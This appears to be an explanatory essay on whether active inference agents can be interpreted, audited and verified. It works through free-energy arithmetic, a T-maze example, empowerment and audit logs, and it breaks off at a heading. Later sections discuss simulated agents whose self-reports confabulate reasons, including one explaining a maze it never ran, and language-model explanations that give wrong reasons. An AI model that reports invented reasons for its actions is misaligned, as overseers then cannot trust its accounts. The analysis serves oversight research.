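# Can active inference agents be interpreted, audited and formally verified?

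## Active inference agents and what it means to check one

Active inference began in neuroscience as a theory of perception and action, and is now also used to build artificial agents. Its main author is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. An active inference agent holds an explicit probabilistic model of its surroundings, and uses that model and its sensor readings to infer what state the world is in. It then favours the action with the lowest expected free energy, a score that is lower the better the action's likely results match the agent's preferences and the more the agent would learn from them. Advocates claim that a person overseeing such an agent can inspect the model and see why the agent acted as it did, because the model consists of labelled probabilities.

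### The generative model

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations, $p(o,s)$. A hidden state $s$ is a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, and an observation $o$ is what its sensors register. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of warmth, where the sensation is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. The joint distribution factors into a prior $p(s)$, the probability of each state before any observation, and a likelihood $p(o|s)$, the probability of each observation given each state. The model is called generative because one can use it to generate observations, by drawing a state from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood. Inference goes in the opposite direction, from an observation to the states that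 might have caused it.

The result of inference is a belief, which in this literature means only a probability distribution. An agent that assigns probability 0.7 to a door being locked and 0.3 to it being unlocked stores those two numbers as its belief. Da Costa and colleagues state that they do not mean beliefs in the everyday sense, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives an example of a model small enough to check by hand. In it, 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 95% of them and 15% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to only about 6%, because far more people are healthy than ill.

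### Inference by minimising variational free energy

Bayes' rule requires dividing by $p(o)$, the total probability of the observation, and that means summing over every combination of hidden variables. For the medical test the sum has two terms. For a model with 80 unknowns of ten possible values each it has $10^{80}$, which de Vries compares to the number of electrons in the universe. Active inference agents therefore search instead of summing. They take a candidate distribution $q(s)$, score it, and adjust it until the score stops falling. The score is the variational free energy:

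$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o|s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average weighted by $q$, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another (it is zero when they match and positive otherwise). Complexity is the distance the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation that actually arrived. Applied to a positive result in de Vries's medical test, the formula gives these values for three candidate beliefs, in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce:

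| Probability of illness under $q$ | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (ignores the test) | 0.00 | −1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.06 (Bayes' rule) | 0.06 | −1.79 | 1.85 |
| 0.95 (ignores how rare the disease is) | 4.18 | −0.14 | 4.32 |

The belief in the last row explains the positive result very well but is penalized for moving very far from the prior. The belief given by Bayes' rule has the lowest score.

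That is no accident of the numbers. The same formula rearranges into

$$F[q] = -\ln p(o) + D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big]$$

where $-\ln p(o)$ is the surprise, a measure of how improbable the observation is under the model. A positive test has a total probability of 0.158, so its surprise is 1.85 nats. Since the second term can't be negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and it touches the bound exactly when $q$ equals the true posterior. Machine-learning researchers know the same quantity with its sign flipped as the evidence lower bound.

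In larger models the search rarely reaches the exact posterior, because the agent considers only distributions of some convenient form. Da Costa and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, which treats the hidden states at different moments as independent given the plan. So a number read from a working agent may be an approximate posterior probability, and its accuracy varies between models.

### Choice by minimising expected free energy

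Variational free energy scores beliefs against observations that the agent already has. Planning concerns observations that it has yet to make, so the agent averages over the ones its model predicts. For an action $a$, the expected free energy is

$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big[q(s|o,a)\,\|\,q(s|a)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

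A preference, $p_C(o)$, is a probability distribution that gives higher probability to more desirable observations, which the agent acts to bring about. The information gain is the expected change in belief from making the observation. If the agent considers two states equally likely and the observation will reveal which is true, the gain is $\ln 2$ nats (about 0.69), or one bit. If the observation is unrelated to the state, the gain is zero. The preference and information gain terms are in the same unit, so the agent can trade one against the other. For example, an agent in a two-armed maze may read a cue before picking an arm. How often it does so depends on the strength of its preferences, because spreading the preference values further apart gives each nat of information less relative weight.

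For an agent that is also learning how its world works, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, also subtract the expected information gain about the model's parameters. This makes the agent favour actions that would teach it about cause and effect. Da Costa and colleagues derive the formula with preference and information gain as a lower bound on a longer expression. Researchers use several versions of $G$, which need not agree.

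An agent usually scores whole sequences of actions, or policies, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$Q(\pi) \propto e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}$$

When the precision $\gamma$ is 1, a policy that scores one nat lower than another is about 2.7 times as probable. As $\gamma$ rises, the best policy gets nearly all the probability. The agent then executes the most probable action or draws one at random, depending on how the programmer set it up.

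The number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. With four actions and ten steps, there are more than a million. Da Costa and colleagues describe a pruning rule in which the agent stops evaluating a policy once its score is much worse than the best so far, but they concede that pruning alone isn't enough for long horizons.

### The A, B, C and D tables

Most agents that researchers call readable have finitely many states, observations and actions. Their generative model then takes the form of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable", as *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) defines it, means that each observation carries incomplete information about the state. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference*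 (2026) gives the standard four components, which the medical example can illustrate once the agent has a treatment to choose:

| Table | Contents | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | Probability of each observation in each hidden state | A positive test: 0.95 if ill, 0.15 if healthy |
| B, transition | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Chance of recovery with treatment and without it |
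| C, preference | Preferred distribution over observations | Negative tests more probable than positive ones |
| D, initial belief | Probability of each state at the start | 0.01 ill, 0.99 healthy |

*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that if A is an identity matrix, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, because each state produces a unique observation and nothing is hidden. Programmers often store C as unnormalised log-probabilities, so entries of 0 and 2 correspond to preferred probabilities of about 12% and 88%. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) treats A, B and D as the agent's world model and C as one of its value parameters, along with the precision $\gamma$ and a table E of any built-in biases towards particular policies.

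C plays the same role as a reward function in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Mazzaglia and colleagues say the difference is that reward comes from the environment, whereas preferences belong to the agent and go with it into any environment. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Da Costa and colleagues show that minimising expected free energy without the information-gain term is the same as maximising expected utility. A designer can also make mistakes in C as easily as in a reward function, but C gives an inspector a place to look for the agent's goal.

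An active inference agent can have preferences over hidden states as well as observations, and *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) allows both. The choice matters for oversight because an agent that prefers negative test results may score as well by its own measure when the test is broken as when the patient is healthy.

The four tables describe the world as the agent models it. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) distinguishes the generative model from the generative process, which is the environment that produces the observations, and treats the columns of A and B as the agent's approximations to that process. Someone may have entered those columns by hand, or the agent may have learned them. In the learning rule that Da Costa and colleagues give, each observation adds to a running tally for the states the agent infers it was in at the time, so a mistaken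 inference about the state also enters the tally.

### From a theory of the brain to software

Friston set out the free-energy principle in papers published in 2005 and 2009 as an account of how brains process information. It built on the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference about the causes of sensation. Early models worked in continuous time. Discrete models suited laboratory tasks in which a person chooses among a few options, and in 2020 Da Costa and colleagues listed their use in simulations of eye movements, reading, visual neglect and hallucinations, and in an agent that played the video game Doom.

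General-purpose tools followed. Heins, Millidge, Friston and colleagues (2022) presented *pymdp*, a Python library for active inference in discrete state spaces. De Vries recommends RxInfer, a Julia toolbox that automatically carries out inference on a model the programmer supplies. He advocates active inference but calls the engineering case for it "largely unvalidated", because researchers have shown most of the advantages he lists in small experiments but have not yet stress-tested them in large real-time deployments.

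### The principle and the recipe

Active inference began as a theory of the brain and was later applied to software, so the same terms now refer to two different things. Much of the argument about transparency seems to come from confusing them.

The free-energy principle holds that any physical system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. The derivation assumes that the system keeps returning to a characteristic range of states, and that a boundary, the Markov blanket, screens its inside from its outside. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a bacillus, treating the cell membrane as its senses and the filaments of its internal skeleton as its means of action. If the assumptions hold, the inside of the bacillus changes as though it were inferring what lies outside. This description can be true even if no likelihood table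 can be found in the cell.

Friston has said that the free energy principle cannot be falsified, and has compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in mechanics. Da Costa and colleagues therefore separate the principle from a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations a brain might use to carry it out. Experiments can count against a process theory.

Active inference can also be used as a recipe for building agents. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* reduces it to two procedures: specify a probabilistic model of the observations, then process every observation by minimising free energy under that model. An engineer who follows this recipe has put a model in the machine's memory and can identify where it is.

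De Vries acknowledges a gap between the principle and the recipe for building agents. In the physical derivation, the equations fix how the internal states move. He says they don't require us to read those states as the parameters of a belief about the outside world, and more than one such reading is possible. For an artificial agent, the designer chooses the reading. So an inspector can't learn what a particular agent contains from a successful derivation of the principle, and doesn't need the principle to inspect an agent built by the recipe.

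A model built into an agent may not correspond to anything, though. Da Costa and colleagues warn that an agent's hidden states "may or may not exist in the external world", and Mazzaglia and colleagues add that two agents facing the same observations may organise their internal states differently. A row in the A table can therefore be easy to find but not represent anything a person would recognise.

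### Four ways to check an agent

People who call an agent "transparent" may have any of four properties in mind.

- An internal state is *interpretable* if a person can state what it means and test the statement. If a stored number is supposed to be the probability that the patient is ill, then raising it by hand should make the agent act as it does with patients who are probably ill.
- An agent is *auditable* if an outsider can reconstruct its past decisions and check them.
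- An agent is *formally verified* if a mathematical proof or an exhaustive search shows that it satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions.
- An agent is *predictable*, for a given observer, if that observer can forecast what it will do in situations where nobody has yet seen it act.

Interpretability, auditability and formal verifiability don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases. For example, a lookup table can list one move for every position in noughts and crosses. A computer can play the table against every possible opponent and establish that it never loses. This fully verifies the table, but the table contains no reason for any move and no internal state to interpret.

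If the operator of a large neural network has saved its weights, inputs and random seeds, an outsider can rerun a past decision and confirm that the network produced it. The network is auditable in that sense, even if nobody can say what any of its internal numbers represents. Conversely, an agent with four labelled tables is easy to read now, but if it overwrites its beliefs at every step and keeps no log, nobody can reconstruct what it did earlier.

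A pedestrian who has watched a traffic light for a week can predict its changes without having seen inside it. An active inference agent can be fully readable but still hard to predict. If two policies have equal expected free energy and the agent chooses between them at random, someone who knows every number in the agent will still guess wrong half the time. Formal verification could nevertheless prove that the same agent never takes some third, forbidden action.

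A formal proof about what an active inference agent will do usually has to assume something about the environment. If that assumption comes from the agent's own A and B tables, the proof applies to the environment as the agent models it, and the real patient or road may behave differently.

### The advocates' claim and the critics' reply

In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for transparency. They argue that the factors in a generative model carry explicit labels, so a user can read each factor's contribution directly from the structure, and that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem". *Active Inference* (2026) goes further and traces any odd behaviour to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or mistaken model assumptions.

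Albarracin and colleagues, all affiliated with the VERSES Research Lab, which works on active inference, propose an architecture but report no experiment with it. The list of three places where an agent can go wrong (its beliefs, preferences and assumptions) also looks too short. An agent that uses a mean-field approximation, or that prunes a policy before it has finished evaluating it, can go wrong in the calculation even when all three are sound.

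Critics answer that the free-energy principle fits almost anything that persists, so we learn very little about what is inside a system from knowing that it minimises free energy. They argue that labels don't solve this problem, because a name in the source code reflects what the programmer intended a variable to mean, and the variable may have come to do something else.

Albarracin and colleagues, who are themselves advocates, concede in passing that any agent that survives can be described as minimising free energy. The description therefore follows from survival and is not evidence of any particular mechanism. This objection is weak against an agent whose four tables a person wrote by hand, because those tables are the mechanism. It is much stronger against an agent that learned its hidden states from raw data, because somebody still has to find out what those states mean.

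## Reading one decision from a model written by hand

Anyone can check every decision of a small enough agent by hand, so such an agent is the most favourable case for the advocates. The maze agent starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds food and the other gives a shock, and the food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent can enter an arm, where it has to stay, or read a cue that points to one of the arms. In its model, the cue is correct 90% of the time. The agent looks only one step ahead and takes the action with the lowest expected free energy.

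### Two choices, worked in full

The hidden state is the location of the food, left or right. The four tables are short:

- A: if the food is on the left, going left brings food and going right brings a shock, both with certainty, and the cue reads "left" with probability 0.9. If the food is on the right, the same holds with left and right exchanged.
- B: nothing the agent does moves the food.
- C: the log preferences are +2 for food, −4 for a shock and 0 for either cue reading.
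- D: each location has probability 0.5.

A fuller model would include the agent's position among the hidden states, but leaving it out doesn't change the scores because the agent always knows its position. Converted to probabilities, the preferences are 79% for food, 0.2% for a shock and about 11% for each cue reading. Using these instead of the raw entries would add 2.24 to every score, which wouldn't change the ranking.

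At the start, an arm brings food or a shock with equal probability. Whatever the agent finds there also settles where the food was, which is worth $\ln 2$ nats:

$$G(\text{arm}) = -\big[0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-4)\big] - 0.693 = 1 - 0.693 = 0.307$$

The cue has a log preference of 0, so only its information counts. Before the reading, the agent's uncertainty (the entropy of its belief) is 0.693 nats. Either reading leaves it with a belief of 0.9 against 0.1, and the uncertainty that remains is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$. The difference is the information gain:

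$$G(\text{cue}) = 0 - (0.693 - 0.325) = -0.368$$

The cue has the lower score, so the agent reads it. Suppose it reads "left". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the food is on the left becomes $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$, and the agent scores its options again. The left arm now has an expected log preference of $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 1.4$, and the right arm has $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.4$. Either arm would remove the remaining 0.325 nats of uncertainty, while reading the cue again would remove only 0.146 nats on average. The model treats the second reading as independent of the first given the food's location, so the second would agree with probability 0.82 and raise the belief to 0.988, or disagree and return it to 0.5.

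| Moment | Action | Expected log preference | Expected information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Either arm | −1.0 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Start | Cue | 0 | 0.368 | **−0.368** |
| After "left" | Left arm | 1.4 | 0.325 | **−1.725** |
| After "left" | Right arm | −3.4 | 0.325 | 3.075 |
| After "left" | Cue again | 0 | 0.146 | −0.146 |

The agent enters the left arm.

### The explanation an observer can read off

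An observer with the tables and this arithmetic could explain the decision as follows. The agent did not know which arm held the food. Either arm carried an even chance of a shock, which the agent avoids more strongly than it seeks food, so both arms scored worse than the harmless cue. The cue then read "left", which raised the probability of food on the left from 0.5 to 0.9. At those odds the food outweighed the risk of a shock, so the agent entered the left arm.

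The agent read the cue to avoid the shock. Most people who watched it would probably say that it was curious, or that it read the cue to find the food afterwards, but both explanations are false. Curiosity would have favoured an arm, which offers nearly twice as much information as the cue. And because the agent looks only one step ahead, its score for reading the cue doesn't include any food it might reach afterwards. If we delete the information-gain term, the agent makes the same two choices. It first picks the cue, which scores 0 against 1 for the arms (lower is better), and then the left arm, which scores −1.4 against 0 for the cue. If we keep that term but raise the log preference for a shock from −4 to −2, the arms score −0.693 and the agent goes straight into one.

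I think this result partly supports the advocates, since the tables let an observer decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

 

It also counts against the simplest version of their claim. The observer had to do the calculation as well as know the agent's belief (50–50) and its preference (food over shocks), because both false explanations use the same belief and preference.

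### The same maze with different hidden states

Philip Wilson and colleagues built almost the same maze in *Active Inference*, with cheese as the food and a cue that is always right. Their agent also looks one step ahead and reads the cue, but it reads the cue to gain information. In their model the cue is worth one bit (0.693 nats) and an arm is worth nothing.

The difference comes from how the designers divided up the hidden states. In Wilson and colleagues' model, entering either arm leads to a single hidden state in which cheese and shock are equally probable, so the agent has nothing to learn about which state it is in. Reading the cue leads to one of two other states, and the reading shows which. The maze agent's hidden state is the location of the food, which is fixed before the agent acts, so opening an arm reveals it.

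*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016), a tutorial on estimating a person's beliefs and preferences from their choices, contains another version written by hand. In its tables, a hidden "context" determines exactly where the cue points, and the arm it points to holds a reward with some high probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the uncertainty moves from the cue to the arms, and the maze agent's two information values swap.

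| What the hidden state stands for | Information from an arm (nats) | Information from the cue (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the food, with a 90% reliable cue | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Direction of the cue, with food there 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| One state for both arms and two for the cue, which is always right | 0 | 0.693 |

The models in the top two rows make identical predictions for an agent that reads the cue once and then enters an arm. In both, for example, 45% of trials have a cue that reads "left" and food on the left. However, the models give different values for how much the agent expected to learn from the cue. This value is easy to read, but it partly reflects a choice the designer made. Schwartenbeck and Friston say that defining the hidden states, rather than filling in the tables, is "the greatest challenge".

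### Empowerment

Wilson and colleagues also use their maze to measure agency. Their measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

Here $I(A;O)$ is the mutual information between the action and the observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. If an agent has $n$ actions whose results never overlap, its empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits. Actions with the same predicted results count as one.

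In Wilson and colleagues' maze, the agent starts with three actions, but left and right both lead to an even mixture of cheese and shock, so it has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. Once the agent is in an arm, every action brings the same observation, so empowerment is 0. After the cue, each action has a different, predictable result, and empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency. This section's maze agent would reach only 1.29 bits after reading its cue, because what an arm holds is still uncertain.

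An inspector can calculate all of this from the agent's tables, without running the agent. But the authors point out that the measure is sensitive to how the designer codes the observations. In the standard version of the maze in the *pymdp* library, the agent also observes its position, which gives 24 combined observations. Every action then has a distinct result, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

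The paper concludes that, as an agent's empowerment rises, overseers must rely less on physical constraints and more on shaping its preferences. The evidence for this is thin. One agent's empowerment goes from 1 bit to 1.585 bits and then to 0 within two moves, so the measure seems to describe the agent's situation more than the kind of agent it is. The simulation also doesn't test any of the controls.

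### The argument for built-in readability

The paper's argument for readability doesn't depend on empowerment. It starts from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that we explain an action by identifying the beliefs and desires that caused it. Someone turns on the light to get to the fridge, because they want to eat and believe that the fridge is in the kitchen. Wilson and colleagues find the same pattern in an active inference agent, as a chain that runs from updating beliefs, through scoring policies against preferences, to selecting a policy and acting. Put as premises, the argument is:

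1. Every variable in the agent has a defined role in a probability calculation.
2. Those roles are belief-like or desire-like.
3. Identifying the beliefs and desires that caused an action explains it.
4. So an observer who inspects the variables can explain what the agent did.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "can explain" means. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and he distinguished several senses. He wrote mainly about models that learn to predict labels from examples, but his distinctions apply here too.

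A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if we understand the procedure that produces its answers, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution. Lipton contrasts these three properties with *post-hoc* explanation, which gives useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model reached it.

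The maze agent passes all three tests of transparency. Its arithmetic takes a few minutes, each entry has a plain description, and Bayes' rule gives one answer. Larger agents can fail any of these tests. For instance, an agent that uses a mean-field approximation may reach different beliefs depending on where its search starts.

#### A defined role does not make a number true

Premise 1 holds for any agent a person has built from the four tables. But a number's role determines only how the agent uses it, so the number can still be wrong. Suppose the cue in the real maze is broken and points at random, while the A table still lists it as 90% reliable. The agent reads "left", moves its belief to 0.9 and enters the left arm, where it gets a shock half the time. Under the agent's model, entering the arm has an expected log preference of 1.4, but the real average is −1.

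The explanation of the action is still correct, since the agent did enter the arm because of that 0.9. But an observer who takes the 0.9 as a fact about the maze will be wrong. Wilson and colleagues accept this when they write that an agent needs some model of the world to act, whether or not the model is correct.

Lipton describes a case in which a similar misreading could have done harm. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had in fact died less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less of it. Anyone could see that the model's entry for asthma lowered the risk, but they couldn't tell from the entry why.

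#### Beliefs and preferences have the same form

Premise 2 relies on a distinction between belief and desire that philosophers trace to David Hume. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it. Wilson and colleagues treat the agent's posterior over hidden states as its beliefs and its preferences over observations as its desires. They acknowledge a dispute over whether a theory that represents both as probabilities can distinguish them.

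The dispute matters in practice because an inspector who does not know the formula for $G$ could easily mistake a preference for a forecast. Schwartenbeck and Friston give a reward a log preference of +4 and a neutral outcome 0, and describe this as the agent's belief that a reward is about 55 times as likely. Taken literally, that belief would be wildly optimistic. Similarly, the maze agent's C table gives food a probability of 79%, while its A and D tables together predict food in an arm only 50% of the time. This difference is not an error, because the 79% enters the formula for $G$ as a preference.

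So the premise holds for hand-written agents, as long as the reader knows how the agent uses each table. Albarracin and colleagues set a similar condition, saying that a user "fluent in the operation of such models" can interpret and audit the agent. A patient or a passenger would usually not meet this condition.

#### The labels belong to the designer

Albarracin and colleagues rest much of their case on explicit labels. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to this kind of reasoning in 1976, in a passage that *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes. He called program names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" wishful mnemonics, because a programmer who uses one assumes what still needs to be shown. He suggested renaming the program "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

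The maze agent does well on this test. If we rename "food on the left" as G0034, an inspector can still see from the A table that, in state G0034, going left brings the observation with the highest preference. An inspector who also knows which motor turns the agent left and which sensor detects food can tell what G0034 means without the original label.

Suppose instead that a programmer swaps the names of the two hidden states without changing any numbers. The agent behaves exactly as before, but according to a printout, it entered the left arm because it was 90% sure that the food was on the right. Someone would notice this in a table with two columns, but milder confusions can get through even in careful work. Schwartenbeck and Friston describe their context variable in one place as the side where the reward is, and in another as the arm that the cue indicates. Their A table fits the second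 description, since the reward can be missing from the arm that the cue indicates.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest that shared standards for modelling the world could make larger systems readable too. They name one that an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers working group is developing, and disclose that they contribute to it. A standard would help two designers use "left arm" in the same way, but somebody would still have to compare a particular variable with the sensors, the motors and the world to show that it tracks the left arm.

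#### Large tables defeat the reader

Even the maze model has 319 numbers in A, B and C, though the problem has only one binary unknown. Schwartenbeck and Friston use eight hidden states (four positions for each of two contexts), seven observations and four actions, so the A table has 56 entries, each of the four B tables has 64, and C has seven. Most of the entries are 0 or 1, so a patient reader can work through them.

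The growth after that is steep. *Simulating Emotions*, a paper that models how people infer their own emotions, explains that the A table specifies the outcomes for each combination of hidden states. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations, and a full table needs a column for each. Long plans can also make an agent hard to follow, even if its tables fit on a page. Lipton allows for this case by distinguishing the size of a model from the amount of computation it takes to reach an answer.

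He also denies that any class of model is interpretable by nature. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) similarly concludes that designers have to pursue interpretability and can't assume their choice of model will provide it.

The advocates' best reply is that designers usually split the hidden states into separate factors, such as position and context, and give each factor its own transition table. Twenty independent yes-or-no features then need 20 small tables for each action instead of one with about a trillion entries. Wilson and colleagues say that explanation improves when each state variable corresponds to one meaningful feature of the environment, and Albarracin and colleagues propose a hierarchy that links detailed information to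 more abstract levels. Splitting the states could work well where the world divides into nearly independent parts. Where the features interact, the designer has to restore the large tables or accept a model that is easier to read but less accurate because it omits the interactions.

Albarracin and colleagues also propose that a language model could put the agent's reasoning into words for people who can't read the tables. In Lipton's terms, this would be a post-hoc explanation, and he warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. For example, a language model could easily write "I read the cue to find out where the food was" for the maze agent, which would give the wrong reason for reading the cue.

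## Auditing an agent from its records, its own reports and its behaviour

An auditor usually examines an agent after it has acted and its beliefs have changed. The evidence may be a log of the agent's calculations, the agent's own explanation, or only a list of its actions. With a complete log, the auditor can determine why the agent acted as it did, but an explanation or a list of actions is much less conclusive.

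### Replaying a decision from the log

Wilson and colleagues say that an observer can reliably retrieve each step that led from an agent's beliefs to its action. That is true only if somebody stored the steps. To replay one choice by the maze agent, after the cue has read "left", an auditor needs the following:

| Record | Why the replay needs it | Entry for the maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the code | Programs differ in their formula for $G$, their approximations and their pruning rules | Exact Bayes' rule, one step ahead |
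| Tables and precision | They determine the scores and the choice probabilities | Cue 90% reliable, food +2, shock −4, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Belief before the observation | Bayes' rule starts from it | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Observation | It changes the belief | "Left" |
| Random seed | It settles the draw if the agent chooses at random | The number that started the random generator |
| Belief afterwards, scores and action | The auditor compares them with the replay | 0.9 / 0.1; −1.725, 3.075, −0.146; left arm |

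The last row is worth storing even though the replay recalculates everything in it. If the recalculated scores differ from the stored ones, either the log is incomplete or the agent was running different code.

If an agent chooses its actions at random, an auditor needs the seed to distinguish an unlikely choice from a fault or a falsified log. Suppose the log shows that the agent entered the right arm after the cue read "left". If the agent always takes the action with the lowest score, something went wrong. But if it draws its action at random with a precision of 1, it enters the left arm 82% of the time, reads the cue again 17% of the time and enters the right arm about 0.7% of the time. With the seed, the auditor can rerun the draw and check whether it led to the right arm.

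An auditor needs more records if the agent learns. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes learning as inference about the model's parameters, on a slower timescale than perception. The A table of a learning agent is therefore also a kind of belief, and the auditor needs the version the agent was using when it made the decision.

Suppose the maze agent starts with a tally of nine correct cue readings and one wrong one, and updates the tally after each trial. The cue then breaks and points at random. After 70 more readings, half of them correct, the tally is 44 out of 80, so the agent treats the cue as 55% reliable. On the next trial the cue points left. The agent scores the left arm at 0.012 and a second reading at −0.005, and it picks the lower score, so it reads the cue again. An auditor who replays this decision with the original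 table gets a score of −1.725 for the left arm and wrongly concludes that the agent malfunctioned.

The operator can save the tables at every decision, or save the original tables and every later observation in order. The second method takes less storage, but one missing observation can make every later table wrong.

### Reports from a model of the model

Few people can read such a log, and Albarracin and colleagues want the agent to explain itself to those who can't. Their architecture borrows a three-level model of human attention that Sandved-Smith and colleagues published in 2021. It works as follows:

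1. The bottom level is an ordinary active inference agent, which selects overt actions such as moving or making a recommendation.
2. The middle level takes the bottom level's posterior beliefs as its own observations. From these it infers where the bottom level's attention lies, and it adjusts the precision, or weight, that the bottom level gives to its evidence. Albarracin and colleagues call this a covert action, because nobody outside can observe it.
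3. The top level takes the middle level's posterior beliefs as its observations and infers whether the system is aware of where its attention lies. It also sends predictions down, which can change that attention.
4. A self-report interface, possibly a large language model, turns the contents of these levels into sentences for the user.

In this literature, "transparent" means nearly the opposite of what an auditor means by it. A process is transparent when a system sees through it, as through a clean window, and has no access to the process itself. Introspection makes the process "opaque", meaning that the system can now inspect it.

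Researchers have simulated parts of this system. *Metacognitive Feelings* describes what appears to be the same attention model, in which a simulated agent drifted between mind-wandering and focus during a task. Albarracin and colleagues also cite a 2019 model that reports its own emotional states. They do not build or test the combined system, with three levels and a language model on top.

#### An agent that explained a maze it had never run

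For self-report, Albarracin and colleagues point to a proof of concept in Parr and Pezzulo's *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (2021). The agent has two levels and faces another T-maze. The lower level solves the maze and handles words. The upper level tracks the stage of the task (solving, listening or answering), the two moves and the location of the reward. After the maze, the agent is asked to explain either its first move or its second.

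In both of the main simulations, the agent read the cue, inferred that the reward was on the right and went there. When asked about its first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was and had explored the cue location. When asked about its second move, it answered that it had known where the reward was and had gone to find it. Both answers match the beliefs the simulation recorded at the time.

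Parr and Pezzulo then put the question to an agent that had never been in the maze. It answered that it hadn't known where the reward was, but that it had gone straight to the reward on the left. When they let it answer again, with its first answer as evidence, it said that it had guessed the location and guessed wrong. They call this "a perfectly internally consistent, if confabulated, story".

They compare this agent to people who confabulate because of disrupted connections between brain regions, as if no memory of the maze had reached the part that has to answer. But they also hypothesise that all insight into one's own actions is confabulation, which the evidence constrains to varying degrees. Much like an outside observer, the upper level infers why the agent acted by finding the explanation that best fits the moves. The explanation is sensible if the upper level has a good record of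 the moves, but without any record it produces an explanation from its prior.

Answering questions also changes the agent's beliefs. When the agent hears itself give a reason, it treats this as further evidence for that reason. In the ordinary simulations too, it became more confident about the maze while answering. An auditor should therefore save the agent's beliefs before asking it anything.

#### Whether such a report is faithful

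A report is faithful if it describes the states and calculations that actually produced the action. Parr and Pezzulo's simulation gives reasonable evidence that a second model can report the agent's beliefs correctly. The evidence about reasons is weaker, because the programmers specified which reason goes with which move. When the question is about a first move that went to the cue, the upper level predicts the words "did not know", "explored" and "the cue". If the same reporting level were attached to the maze agent, it would produce a report that the agent had explored, even though the agent read the cue to avoid a shock.

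The three-level architecture has a similar gap. In Albarracin and colleagues' description, each level passes its posterior belief about states up to the next. It does not pass up the expected free energies used to choose between actions, so the higher level has to estimate them.

A report about beliefs can be wrong even when the second model's inference is perfect. Suppose the middle level starts with a 95% probability that the bottom level is confident, and receives a signal about this that is correct 80% of the time. One signal of "unsure" lowers the probability of confidence only to 83%, so the agent reports that it is confident. That report follows correctly from Bayes' rule, but it is wrong if the bottom level is actually unsure, which may be the case the auditor cares about.

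We can test fairly directly whether an agent's reports are faithful by changing a number in the bottom level and seeing whether the report changes to match. If we raise the maze agent's log preference for a shock from −4 to −2, it enters an arm at once, and the agent should report that the shock now matters less. An auditor with a full log can also compare each report with the stored scores. The report gives that auditor no additional evidence, though it may still help a patient or a passenger who has no use for the scores.

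### Beliefs and preferences held as sentences

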